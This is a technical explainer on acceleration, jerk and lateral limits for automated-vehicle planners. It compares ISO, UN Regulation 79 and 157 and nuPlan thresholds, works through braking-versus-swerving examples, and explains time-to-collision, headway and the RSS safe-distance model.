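| Source | Braking (m/s²) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Purpose | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Winkel and colleagues | 1.13 | 1.23 | none | Edge of acceptable for seated passengers | Comfort |
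| Hoberock, as reported by de Winkel and colleagues | 1.08–1.47 | 1.08–1.47 | 2.94 | Public transport outside emergencies | Comfort |
| *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* | none | none | 0.9 | Comfortable ride | Comfort |
| ISO 15622, 2002 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Cruise control with a driver | Normal operation |
| ISO 15622, 2010 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Cruise control with a driver | Normal operation |
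| nuPlan | 4.05 | 2.40 | 4.13 | Scoring planners against expert drivers | Normal operation |
| *Balancing Progress and Safety* | 8 | 8 | none | Range of a simulated car | Near physical capability |

The figures are not fully comparable because ISO averages braking over two seconds and the rate at which braking builds up over one second, while nuPlan checks the peak. A cruise control could increase its braking steadily at 2.5 m/s³, reach 6 m/s² and immediately release the brakes without breaking either ISO limit, but it would fail nuPlan's check by a wide margin.

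Rules on automatic emergency braking set a minimum, whereas the limits in the table set a maximum. The Australian Government (2021), for example, requires such systems in cars and light goods vehicles to avoid rear-end collisions or make them less severe. The minimum in such a rule specifies how much braking the car must be able to produce in an emergency, but gives engineers no reason to limit braking to that level if the tyres allow more.

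### An obstacle 20 metres ahead

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with an obstacle 20 metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, it needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². After 20 metres its speed is still √(13.9² − 2 × 3 × 20) = 8.5 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres.

Braking at ISO's 3.5 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to 26 km/h. The car has to brake at 4.8 m/s² or more to avoid the collision. If the obstacle is a pedestrian, the risk of severe injury at 31 km/h is between 10% and 25%, according to Brian Tefft's estimates.

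Confusing one kind of limit with another is probably the most common error in this work, and misleading labels make it an easy one. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), a simulator study, takes ±2 m/s³ from earlier research as the limit of acceptable jerk and classifies anything beyond it as "unsafe". A driver who brakes hard and stops short of a pedestrian would therefore be classed as unsafe, while one who brakes too gently and hits the pedestrian could still be classed as comfortable.

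The opposite error is to treat the physical limit as normal. A planner that is set to brake at 8 m/s² for every red light can start braking 12 metres before the line. That leaves no spare distance if the road turns out to be wet, and it gives the driver behind little warning.

### Jerk in the first half second

The example assumes that the car brakes at full strength immediately. Under a jerk limit J, its deceleration after t seconds is only J × t, and it has lost J × t²/2 of its speed. The table applies several limits to the same car, which may brake at up to 8 m/s² once it gets there:

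| Jerk limit | Braking after 0.5 s | Speed lost in 0.5 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s³ | 0.45 m/s² | 0.4 km/h | Hits at 46 km/h |
| 2.5 m/s³ | 1.25 m/s² | 1.1 km/h | Hits at 39 km/h |
| 4.13 m/s³ | 2.1 m/s² | 1.9 km/h | Hits at 29 km/h |
| 20 m/s³ | 8 m/s² | 8.6 km/h | Stops in 15 m |
| None | 8 m/s² | 14.4 km/h | Stops in 12 m |

A car with a constant jerk limit of 2.5 m/s³, the ISO value, does worse than one that brakes at only 3 m/s² from the first instant. The jerk-limited car would need 3.2 seconds to reach a deceleration of 8 m/s², but it reaches the obstacle in less than half that time. Raising the braking limit would not help, because the car never gets near it.

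As a rule of thumb, braking that takes t seconds to build up from speed v adds about half of v × t to the stopping distance, because the car travels at nearly full speed for most of that time. Stopping within 20 metres here requires a jerk of at least 6.6 m/s³. An engineer who lifts the braking limit in an emergency therefore has to lift the jerk limit too. Brakes also need a moment to build up pressure, and software cannot remove that delay.

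### Releasing the limit in an emergency

The usual remedy is to keep a comfort limit for ordinary driving and switch to a higher one when a collision threatens:

`limit = 8.0 if emergency else 3.0`

The hard part is computing `emergency`. The obstacle could be a pedestrian or a plastic bag, and a pedestrian could be about to stop at the kerb. The planner has to decide quickly, based on a forecast. In the example, after another 0.57 seconds at 50 km/h, even braking at 8 m/s² would not stop the car in time.

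The vehicle can gain time by braking gently while it checks what the obstacle is. If it brakes at 3 m/s² from the start, it has 1.03 seconds before it must switch to 8 m/s², nearly twice as long as if it didn't brake while checking. If the obstacle turns out to be a bag, the passengers have felt only moderate braking.

Braking fully when there is no need is more dangerous. At 8 m/s², a 70 kg passenger presses against the belt with a force equal to the weight of 57 kg, and someone without a belt may hit the seat in front. Suppose another car is following 15 metres behind, both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 35 km/h, even when braking just as hard. If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², the follower can stop in time by braking at 3.7 m/s². The delay before the brake lights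 come on also takes up part of the reaction time. ISO's 2010 edition allows a delay of 350 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers almost 5 metres.

How sure the car should be of an emergency before it brakes fully depends on the harm that braking could prevent or cause. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the harm that full braking would prevent if it is, and C the harm that full braking would cause if it is not. Full braking is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). If B is nine times C, the car should brake fully when p is above 10%. The threshold is very low with a pedestrian ahead and an empty road behind, but much higher with an unidentified object ahead and a motorcyclist close behind, so a single fixed threshold would be wrong in at least one of these situations.

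Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms, because real emergencies are rare and the planner decides many times a second. At fifteen decisions a second, one false alarm per million decisions means a needless emergency stop about every 18 hours of driving. Developers can require several detections in a row, but each extra check uses up some of the 0.57 seconds. Both needless braking and withheld braking have happened on real roads. US regulators investigated Zoox's robotaxis for braking hard unexpectedly, and the software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 held back its emergency braking.

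### Fixed limits, scaled limits and penalties

A fixed limit is the easiest design to inspect because a tester can verify that the car never brakes harder than 3 m/s². It also reduces the harm a false alarm can cause, but it leads to more collisions in real emergencies.

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, used simulation to measure how limits on acceleration and jerk, both along the road and sideways, affect collisions. They trained driving software on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 10,000 others. Without limits, 0.48% of the simulated cars collided. In the best-performing design, this rose to 1.65% with limits at the extremes of human driving, and to 2.27% with tighter limits based on what seated passengers accept.

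The first increase in collisions overstates the effect of the limits, because the unlimited cars could switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second, which no real car can do. The second comparison is fairer, since human drivers do use the wider range, and the tighter limits raised collisions by more than a third. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write that enforcing limits "costs little". That is reasonable for the share of cars that reached their goal, which fell from 98.7% to 96.9% under the looser limits, but not for collisions. They acknowledge that comfort restricts how well a car can react defensively.

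The limits did not make the cars drive gently either. Under the looser limits, the cars spent about 74% of their driving time accelerating or braking at rates the researchers class as aggressive, because the training reward gave them no incentive to stay below the cap.

A limit that scales with predicted risk avoids the sudden switch between two modes. In a simple version, p is again the probability that the emergency is real:

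`limit = 3.0 + 5.0 * p`

In the 20-metre example, the car may brake at the necessary 4.8 m/s² once p reaches 36%. At 10% it may use only 3.5 m/s² and would hit the obstacle at 26 km/h if that limit stayed the same, but p should rise as the car gets closer and its sensors detect the obstacle more clearly. This design suits uncertain situations best, since moderate evidence leads to moderate braking. However, every error in the forecast also affects the braking limit. If the software reports 10% when the true figure is 50%, the car brakes too weakly, and if p fluctuates, the ride becomes jerky. Testers have to check both that the probabilities are accurate and that the car stays within the limit.

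Rothenhäusler and colleagues object to penalising harsh manoeuvres without also limiting them, because software trained this way still performs them whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. This is useful in an emergency, so the objection matters mainly in ordinary driving, where the benefit may be a few seconds saved.

The effect of a penalty depends on its form as well as its weight. *Balancing Progress and Safety* divides acceleration, steering rate and jerk by their maximum values and subtracts the average of the three from the reward at every time step. For a stop in a straight line, the acceleration terms add up to the same total however hard the car brakes, because a harder stop takes less time. Only the jerk term differs between a hard stop and a gentle one. With steps of a tenth of a second, the total penalty for stopping from 50 km/h is about 6.5 points at 8 m/s² and about 6.0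 at 3 m/s². This penalty would hardly ever prevent an emergency stop, but it also gives the car little reason to brake gently at a red light.

Squaring the acceleration, however, makes the penalty for the harder stop 2.7 times that for the gentler one, so the objective clearly favors braking early.

A fixed limit suits forward acceleration better than braking, because speeding up rarely prevents a crash. At ISO's 2.0 m/s², a car reaches 50 km/h in about seven seconds, which is enough for most city traffic. A car may still need an exception to clear a junction or a railway crossing.

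## Setting limits on sideways movement

Limits on sideways movement affect how fast a car can take a curve and whether it can steer around an obstacle. They can apply to the car's motion, measured by lateral acceleration, lateral jerk and yaw rate, or to its position, measured by lane offset and clearance.

### Lateral acceleration in a curve

A car travelling at speed v around a curve of radius r accelerates towards the centre of the curve at v²/r. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a 60 m radius, that is 3.2 m/s², about a third of g. At 40 km/h it is 2.1 m/s², so a 20% cut in speed lowers the lateral acceleration by 36%.

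The planner can't change the radius of the road, so in a curve a limit on lateral acceleration acts as a speed limit of √(a × r). On the 60 m curve, a limit of 3 m/s² caps the speed at 48 km/h, and a limit of 2 m/s² caps it at 39 km/h. The car has to slow down before it enters the curve. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs 17 metres to go from 50 to 40 km/h.

If a curve tightens and the car reaches its lateral acceleration limit halfway round, it must either exceed the limit or run wide, possibly into oncoming traffic. A hard constraint on lateral acceleration therefore needs an exception, as one on braking does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), the United Kingdom proposed such an exception for steering assistance, to apply when the car could not otherwise hold its lane. The proposal is listed as superseded.

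### Yaw rate, lateral jerk and lane offset

Yaw rate is how fast the car rotates about a vertical axis. Rothenhäusler and colleagues multiply it by speed to get lateral acceleration, with both values taken at the rear axle. On the 60 m curve at 50 km/h, the yaw rate is 0.23 radians per second (rad/s), or 13 degrees per second.

Because yaw rate and lateral acceleration are linked, a separate limit on yaw rate matters mainly at low speed. nuPlan allows a lateral acceleration of 4.89 m/s² and a yaw rate of 0.95 rad/s. A car reaches both limits at 18.5 km/h on a radius of 5.4 metres, which is close to the tightest turn most cars can make. At higher speeds, the lateral acceleration limit is stricter. Yaw rate also helps detect a skid, since a car that rotates faster than its path curves is starting to spin.

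Abrupt steering produces high lateral jerk, which researchers calculate in different ways. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use the rate at which lateral acceleration changes. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* adds a term because the car's forward direction is turning. If a car on the 60 m curve starts braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h and stays on the same line, its lateral jerk is 1.9 m/s³ by the simpler formula and 2.8 m/s³ by the other. The simpler formula is closer to what passengers feel, because they turn with the car. Both results are far above the framework's comfort limit of 0.9 m/s³. Because the formulas give different values, an engineer who copies a jerk limit should also copy the formula used with it.

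Lane offset is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of its lane. Clearance is the gap between the side of the car and a parked car, cyclist or pedestrian. A car often has to increase its lane offset to get enough clearance.

### Published limits and their purposes

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including systems that help a driver stay in lane. The Australian Department of Infrastructure reproduces its third series of amendments in a consultation draft. A manufacturer may declare a maximum lateral acceleration of up to 3 m/s² for cars and vans, and up to 2.5 m/s² for buses and lorries. Lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. A car may exceed the 3 m/s² limit by up to 0.3 m/s² for at most two seconds, so it could take the 60 m curve at 50 km/h only briefly.

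The regulation sets these limits so that the driver can override the steering and the car doesn't behave unexpectedly. The driver has to keep hold of the wheel. As with the cruise control limits, engineers can't assume that 3 m/s² is enough for an ADS in an emergency.

For speeds between 100 and 130 km/h, a car manufacturer must also declare a lateral acceleration of at least 0.8 m/s², and the system must keep the car in its lane at any lateral acceleration below the declared value. This minimum is needed because a car that can't turn hard enough leaves its lane, whereas a braking limit for comfort needs no minimum. According to the text, the car may not be able to reach the declared value in bad weather, on sloping roads or with different tyres.

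AVERE, a European association for electric vehicles, also included weather conditions when it proposed a higher limit on sideways acceleration for cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019) summarises a proposal to allow 4 m/s² at up to 80 km/h if there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4°C. A later version, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, allowed 4 m/s² only up to 60 km/h, with the limit falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h.

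The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers an automated driving system (ADS) that drives in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the system changes lanes or moves partly out of its lane to pass an obstacle, it must aim to add no more than 1 m/s² to any lateral acceleration the road's curvature already requires.

nuPlan's limits are much looser. Its comfort check covers six quantities, which Zhu and colleagues list as longitudinal and lateral acceleration, total jerk, longitudinal jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same thresholds. Lateral jerk has no limit of its own, so it can reach the limit for total jerk, 8.37 m/s³, when the car's speed is steady. A car could take the 60 m curve at 61 km/h and pass.

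| Source | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79, cars and vans | 3.0 | 5, lateral | Steering assistance that a driver can override |
| UN Regulation 79, buses and lorries | 2.5 | 5, lateral | The same |
| UN Regulation 79, lane changes | 1.0 above the curve's own | 5, lateral | The same |
| UN Regulation 157, lane changes | Aim for 1.0 above the curve's own | – | Automated driving on motorways |
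| nuPlan | 4.89 | 8.37, total | Scoring planners against expert drivers |
| *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* | – | 0.9, lateral | Comfortable ride |

Comfort in a curve also depends on speed. American road designers plan for about 0.20 g of unbalanced sideways acceleration at 30 mph but only 0.10 g at 70 mph, because drivers accept less at higher speeds. A single comfort limit for all speeds will be too strict in town or too loose on the motorway.

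### Grip that braking and turning share

A tyre has only so much grip, and it uses the same grip to brake and to turn. To a good approximation, the two accelerations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

`sqrt(braking^2 + lateral^2) <= grip_coefficient * g`

Engineers call this the friction circle, because all the possible combinations lie inside a circle when plotted on a graph. A wet or icy road shrinks the circle. On the 60 m curve at 50 km/h, where turning takes up 3.2 m/s², the grip left for braking depends heavily on the surface:

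| Surface | Coefficient | Total grip | Left for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.9 | 8.8 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² |
| Wet road, worn tyres | 0.5 | 4.9 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| Packed snow | 0.3 | 2.9 m/s² | None (the car slides) |

Separate limits on braking and turning don't account for the grip the two share. nuPlan's limits allow a trajectory that brakes at just under 4.05 m/s² while turning at just under 4.89 m/s², which together need 6.3 m/s² of grip. The wet road in the table has enough grip for either one alone, but a car doing both at once will skid. A planner therefore needs a combined limit based on an estimate of the current grip. Comfort limits can be plotted on the same kind of graph, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues do for three styles of driving, from public transport to aggressive.

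On a dry road, a car that swerves at 4 m/s² can still brake at 7.9 m/s², about 90% of its maximum. On the wet road, it could brake at only 2.8 m/s².

Tall vehicles can also tip over. Ignoring the suspension, a vehicle starts to tip when its lateral acceleration exceeds g × t/(2h), where t is the distance between its left and right wheels and h is the height of its centre of gravity. For a car with t = 1.6 m and h = 0.55 m, the threshold is 14 m/s², but the tyres lose grip at 8.8 m/s², so the car slides first. For a loaded lorry with t = 1.9 m and h = 2 m, the threshold is 4.7 m/s², so the lorry tips before it slides. Soft springs lower the threshold further. Most cars that roll over do so after sliding sideways into a kerb or soft ground, so swerving off the road increases the risk of a rollover.

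### Brake or swerve

Suppose a car has to move 2 metres sideways to miss an obstacle and end up parallel to its lane again. It accelerates sideways over the first metre and slows its sideways motion over the second. At 4 m/s² this takes 2 × √(2/4) = 1.4 seconds. The table compares the distance the car travels along the road during the swerve with the distance it needs to stop. The wet-road figures assume half the grip, so 2 m/s² for the swerve and 4 m/s² for braking.

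| Speed | Swerve, dry | Stop, dry | Swerve, wet | Stop, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20 m | 12 m | 28 m | 24 m |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 31 m | 44 m | 62 m |
| 108 km/h | 42 m | 56 m | 60 m | 113 m |

A swerve takes the same time at any speed, so the distance it needs grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Swerving needs less distance than stopping above about 81 km/h on dry roads and 58 km/h on wet ones. Rain therefore widens the range of speeds at which swerving is the shorter option, but it also makes a skid more likely.

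These figures assume that the car can switch instantly from 4 m/s² to the left to 4 m/s² to the right. Under Regulation 79's everyday jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the same swerve would take at least 2.3 seconds, or 70 metres at 108 km/h, and braking would again need less road than swerving. As with braking, a designer who lifts the acceleration limit for emergencies has to lift the jerk limit too.

### Why many systems prefer to brake

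A car that swerves too late hits the obstacle at almost full speed, but braking late still reduces the impact speed. At 108 km/h with an obstacle 35 metres ahead, braking at 8 m/s² lowers it to 66 km/h. Braking also requires less information. The car has to know what is ahead and, ideally, what is close behind, whereas swerving requires it to know what is beside it and what is approaching in the next lane. A pedestrian may also step in the direction the car is swerving.

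The strongest objection is that a swerve can move the risk onto people who had no part in the original conflict, such as a motorcyclist in the next lane. Koopman and Widen's rule against swerving into a bystander would protect the motorcyclist.

Even an ordinary lane change requires a large gap to traffic approaching from behind. Regulation 79's formula for this gap assumes that the approaching vehicle waits 0.4 seconds before braking, brakes at no more than 3 m/s² and stays at least one second's travel behind. If the car changing lanes is travelling at 90 km/h and the approaching vehicle at 130 km/h, the gap at the start must be at least 50 metres. A later supplement to Regulation 157, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

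Regulation 157 allows an ADS to cross a lane marking to avoid a collision only if crossing is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users. The system needs enough information about what is in front, beside and behind, and it must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake harder than is manageable. It should also avoid crossing if the danger was within sensor range before it became urgent, because it could have slowed down earlier. Regulation 79 is stricter about emergency steering that assists a human driver. The car may not cross a lane marking except to return to its own lane, and where there is no marking it may move sideways by at most 0.75 metres.

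Research planners often have no emergency swerving manoeuvre. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the planner behind the winning entry in that year's nuPlan competition. It considers only the lane centre and 1 metre to either side and, like the planner of Le Large and colleagues, brakes as a last resort.

Scoring can discourage swerves too. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes a version of the NAVSIM score for Autoware, an open-source driving system. One component compares each plan with the previous one and fails it if the root-mean-square difference between their accelerations exceeds 0.7 m/s². A car that replaces a straight, steady plan with a 4 m/s² swerve will fail. Failing lowers the score by at most an eighth, and avoiding a collision still affects it far more, but the component penalises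 the kind of sudden change that an emergency requires.

Motional, the driverless-car company that created nuPlan, notes that when a vehicle ahead stops hard, a quick stop and a quick lane change can both be safe but feel different to passengers. An objective that gives comfort too much weight could favor the lane change and expose other people to the extra risk.

As a middle option, the car can brake and move sideways without leaving its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of space on each side. Moving that far at 4 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres. The sideways movement may be enough to miss a pedestrian at the edge of the lane, and on a dry road it reduces braking only slightly.

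### Smooth driving that hits a cyclist

Suppose a cyclist is riding a metre to the side of a car, and the car drifts towards the cyclist at a lateral acceleration of 0.1 m/s². The car hits the cyclist after about 4.5 seconds. The acceleration is a thirtieth of the Regulation 79 ceiling, and the passengers would probably not notice the movement. At 50 km/h the yaw rate is less than half a degree per second. The drift passes all six of nuPlan's comfort checks, which a sharp swerve to avoid the cyclist could easily fail.

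Limiting lane offset prevents some drifting, but it can also stop the car from giving people room. Knox and colleagues found published reward functions that favour the lane centre or penalise lane changes. They warn that penalising lane changes would discourage a car from moving away from unpredictable pedestrians.

The Autoware Foundation's score shows how this can happen. Its lane-keeping component fails if the car is more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre for two seconds. Consider a two-way road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide, and a cyclist with 0.6-metre handlebars riding 0.75 metres from the kerb. The car overtakes at 40 km/h and spends more than two seconds out of position:

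| Car's offset from lane centre | Gap to the cyclist | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | None (collision) | Whole score is zero |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m | No loss |
| 1.0 m | 0.75 m | Lane keeping fails, costing up to an eighth |
| 1.75 m | 1.5 m | Lane keeping fails, costing up to an eighth |
| 2.25 m | 2.0 m | Whole score is zero, for driving in the oncoming lane |

German traffic rules require drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. The score would rank an overtake at 25 centimetres above one at either distance.

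The score has exceptions that often prevent this. The lane-keeping component does not apply at junctions, in queues or while the car is signalling. Most failures also carry no penalty if the human driver in the recording failed the same check, so a planner loses no points for moving out when that driver did. But if the recorded driver passed the cyclist closely, or met no cyclist, the planner loses points for giving more room.

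On this road, the winning nuPlan planner can't leave the legal distance while overtaking, because its largest offset of 1 metre leaves a gap of only 0.75 metres. When Motional introduced nuPlan, it said the tests would consider how much distance a car keeps when overtaking cyclists. However, none of the eight components of the simulation score that Dauner and colleagues list measures that distance. The closest are collisions and time to collision, and a car passing a cyclist in a straight line with a gap of 25 centimetres scores well on both.

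The obvious remedy is to measure clearance directly and penalise any shortfall:

`cost = cost + w * max(0, required_gap(person_or_object, speed) - gap)`

The required gap should grow with speed and be larger for a cyclist, who may wobble, than for a wall. For a parked car, it should allow for a door, which can open by about a metre. Mobileye's RSS formulas calculate a minimum sideways distance from how quickly two road users could move towards each other. Motional says the amount of space that feels comfortable also depends on the surroundings, such as a concrete wall beside the car. If there isn't enough room to pass, the planner should make the car slow down and wait, so the penalty for a small gap has to outweigh the reward for progress.

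Lane offset can stay in the objective with a small weight, to stop the car from wandering on an empty road. Testers should look at clearance and smoothness together, because low lateral acceleration is a good result only if the car also kept far enough from obstacles. For example, the simulation company Foretellix has a test in which the car must steer around an object in its lane, and the software records both the highest lateral acceleration and the shortest distance to the object.

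## Defining safety by distance and time to other road users

Limits on braking and lateral acceleration are the same on an empty road as they are one metre behind a lorry. Other measures use the positions and speeds of surrounding road users. The simplest of these divide a distance by a speed, while RSS calculates how much room a car needs in case another driver suddenly does something dangerous.

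### Time to collision, time headway and post-encroachment time

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If two cars travel at the same speed, the gap isn't closing and TTC is infinite, even when they are one metre apart. If both are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with that gap and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it half a second later, before most drivers could reach the brake pedal. Some researchers use a modified TTC that includes acceleration, but it gives no warning until the front car starts to brake.

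TTC also doesn't measure how hard the car has to brake. A car closing at speed v with a TTC of T seconds must brake at v/(2T) or more to avoid hitting something that keeps a steady speed. With a TTC of two seconds, that is only 0.5 m/s² if the car is closing at 2 m/s, but 5 m/s² if it is closing at 20 m/s. A fixed TTC threshold would treat these two cases the same, although the first is trivial and the second is an emergency. UN Regulation 157, the rules for automated driving on motorways, defines an "imminent collision risk" as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid (United Nations' 2023 text).

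The regulation's original rule for vehicles that cut in avoids this problem by raising the TTC threshold as closing speed increases. The threshold is the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds, which is the time a car needs to avoid a collision if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a short delay. It is 1.2 seconds at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 2.0 seconds at 20 m/s. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses the regulation's TTC threshold as a pass-or-fail test for cut-ins and its minimum following distance as a pass-or-fail test for ordinary following.

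Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed. It can be used to detect tailgating, since a gap of one metre at 20 m/s is a headway of 0.05 seconds. According to the text on the legal research site Lexploria, the original Regulation 157 applied only up to 60 km/h and required a headway of 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h, rising to 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres, at 60 km/h.

However, headway does not account for the speed of the vehicle in front. A car doing 20 m/s has a headway of two seconds to a vehicle 40 metres ahead, whether that vehicle is also doing 20 m/s or standing still. In the second case the car must immediately brake at 5 m/s². Headway can also cause false alarms. When a faster car overtakes and pulls in, the headway is short for a moment although the gap is growing, and a planner that penalises short headways may brake unnecessarily.

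Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car crosses the same spot a second later, the PET is one second. PET suits junctions and crossings, where road users cross paths rather than follow one another. But it is known only afterwards, so a planner has to use a forecast. PET also doesn't account for speed, and it can make a near miss look safe. A car that brakes hard, stops half a metre from a pedestrian and waits five seconds before driving on has a PET of more than five seconds.

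### The RSS following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows. They considered it impractical to demonstrate safety through test mileage, because they estimated that it would take about thirty billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They started instead from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Because the law doesn't specify exactly what counts as "reasonable", their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines it numerically.

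In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane and the front car suddenly brakes at the maximum rate assumed in the model. The rear car takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates until it does. It then brakes at or above some minimum rate. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

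1. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
2. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop, which makes 81.5 metres in total.
3. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The rear car must therefore start at least 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres behind.

With r for the response time, the general formula is:

`d = v_rear*r + accel*r^2/2 + (v_rear + accel*r)^2/(2*min_brake) - v_front^2/(2*max_brake)`

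If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula compares only the starting and stopping positions, which is enough because the gap is smallest at one of them. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, it is the slower car from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

The argument fails if an engineer sets the rear car's minimum braking rate higher than the front car's maximum. With 8 m/s² for the rear car, 4 m/s² for the front car and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car would gain 4 metres on the front car before its stronger braking took effect. An engineer could easily make this mistake, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher minimum for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

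The result depends heavily on the chosen values. Each row below changes the example in one respect, except the last:

| Change to the example | Safe distance | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| No acceleration during the response | 45.0 m | 2.3 s |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |
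| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 3.1 s |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |
| Response of 0.5 s, no acceleration, both cars brake at 6 m/s² | 10.0 m | 0.5 s |

### The required response and the lateral distance

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap is smaller than the safe distance, and the cars must then follow a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may accelerate no harder than the assumed maximum. After that, it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than its assumed maximum.

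The proof that such a car never hits the one in front works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the formula ensures that the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the distance is safe, so the same reasoning applies to every later dangerous moment.

The lateral rule has the same structure. It assumes that two road users side by side accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake their sideways movement, and it requires a small margin between them at the end to allow for the slight weaving of normal driving. Suppose the response time is 1 second, the maximum lateral acceleration 0.5 m/s², the minimum lateral braking 1 m/s² and the margin 10 centimetres. Two road users with no initial sideways speed would each move 0.375 metres before stopping,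 so the safe lateral distance, including the margin, is 0.85 metres. If one is already moving towards the other at 0.5 m/s, the distance rises to about 1.7 metres.

This rule detects the slow drift that passes every comfort check, in which the car accelerates at 0.1 m/s² towards a cyclist a metre away. With the values above, the lateral distance becomes unsafe after 0.8 seconds, and one second later the car must begin slowing its sideways movement, well before it would reach the cyclist. But 0.85 metres is well below Germany's legal minimum for overtaking a cyclist. RSS calculates the room needed to avoid contact under its assumptions, so traffic law may require more.

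Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close in one direction, which is harmless. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe, and the required response depends on which became unsafe last. If a car alongside moves closer, both cars must stop moving towards each other. If the gap to a car in the same lane shrinks, the rear car must brake. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must take evasive action if it can without causing a different crash.

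### How acceleration limits become assumptions about others

An engineer can enforce a limit of 8 m/s² on a car's own braking in software, but in the RSS formula the same figure describes the car in front, which the engineer does not control. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot determine how well the front car brakes, and that the proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming a very high value makes this less likely, but the rear car then keeps such a large gap that it obstructs traffic and other drivers pull into the space.

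The safe distance also depends on the car's own braking limits, which determine the minimum braking the formula can assume. In the example, the distance grows to 77 metres if an engineer never lets the car exceed a comfort limit of 3 m/s², but it is 36 metres if the car reliably switches to 6 m/s² in an emergency. An engineer who allows the shorter gap therefore depends on the software that detects emergencies.

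Other drivers also depend on how the car brakes. If everyone follows RSS with maximum braking set at 8 m/s², a car that brakes at 9 m/s² breaks the assumption used to set the following driver's gap. A needless emergency stop can therefore be a fault under RSS even when the car behind causes the impact.

### Parameters, perception and blame

The main criticism of RSS is that its proof holds only if its inputs are accurate. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argued in 2019 that slopes, curves and road surfaces change how hard each car can brake, and that allowing for the worst combination may make a car too cautious to be useful. Suppose a car follows at 36.3 metres, assuming it can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road with worn tyres it manages only 4.9 m/s², while the car in front has new tyres and brakes at 7 m/s². The following car now needs 41.8 metres, so in the worst case it will crash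 even though it followed the rule.

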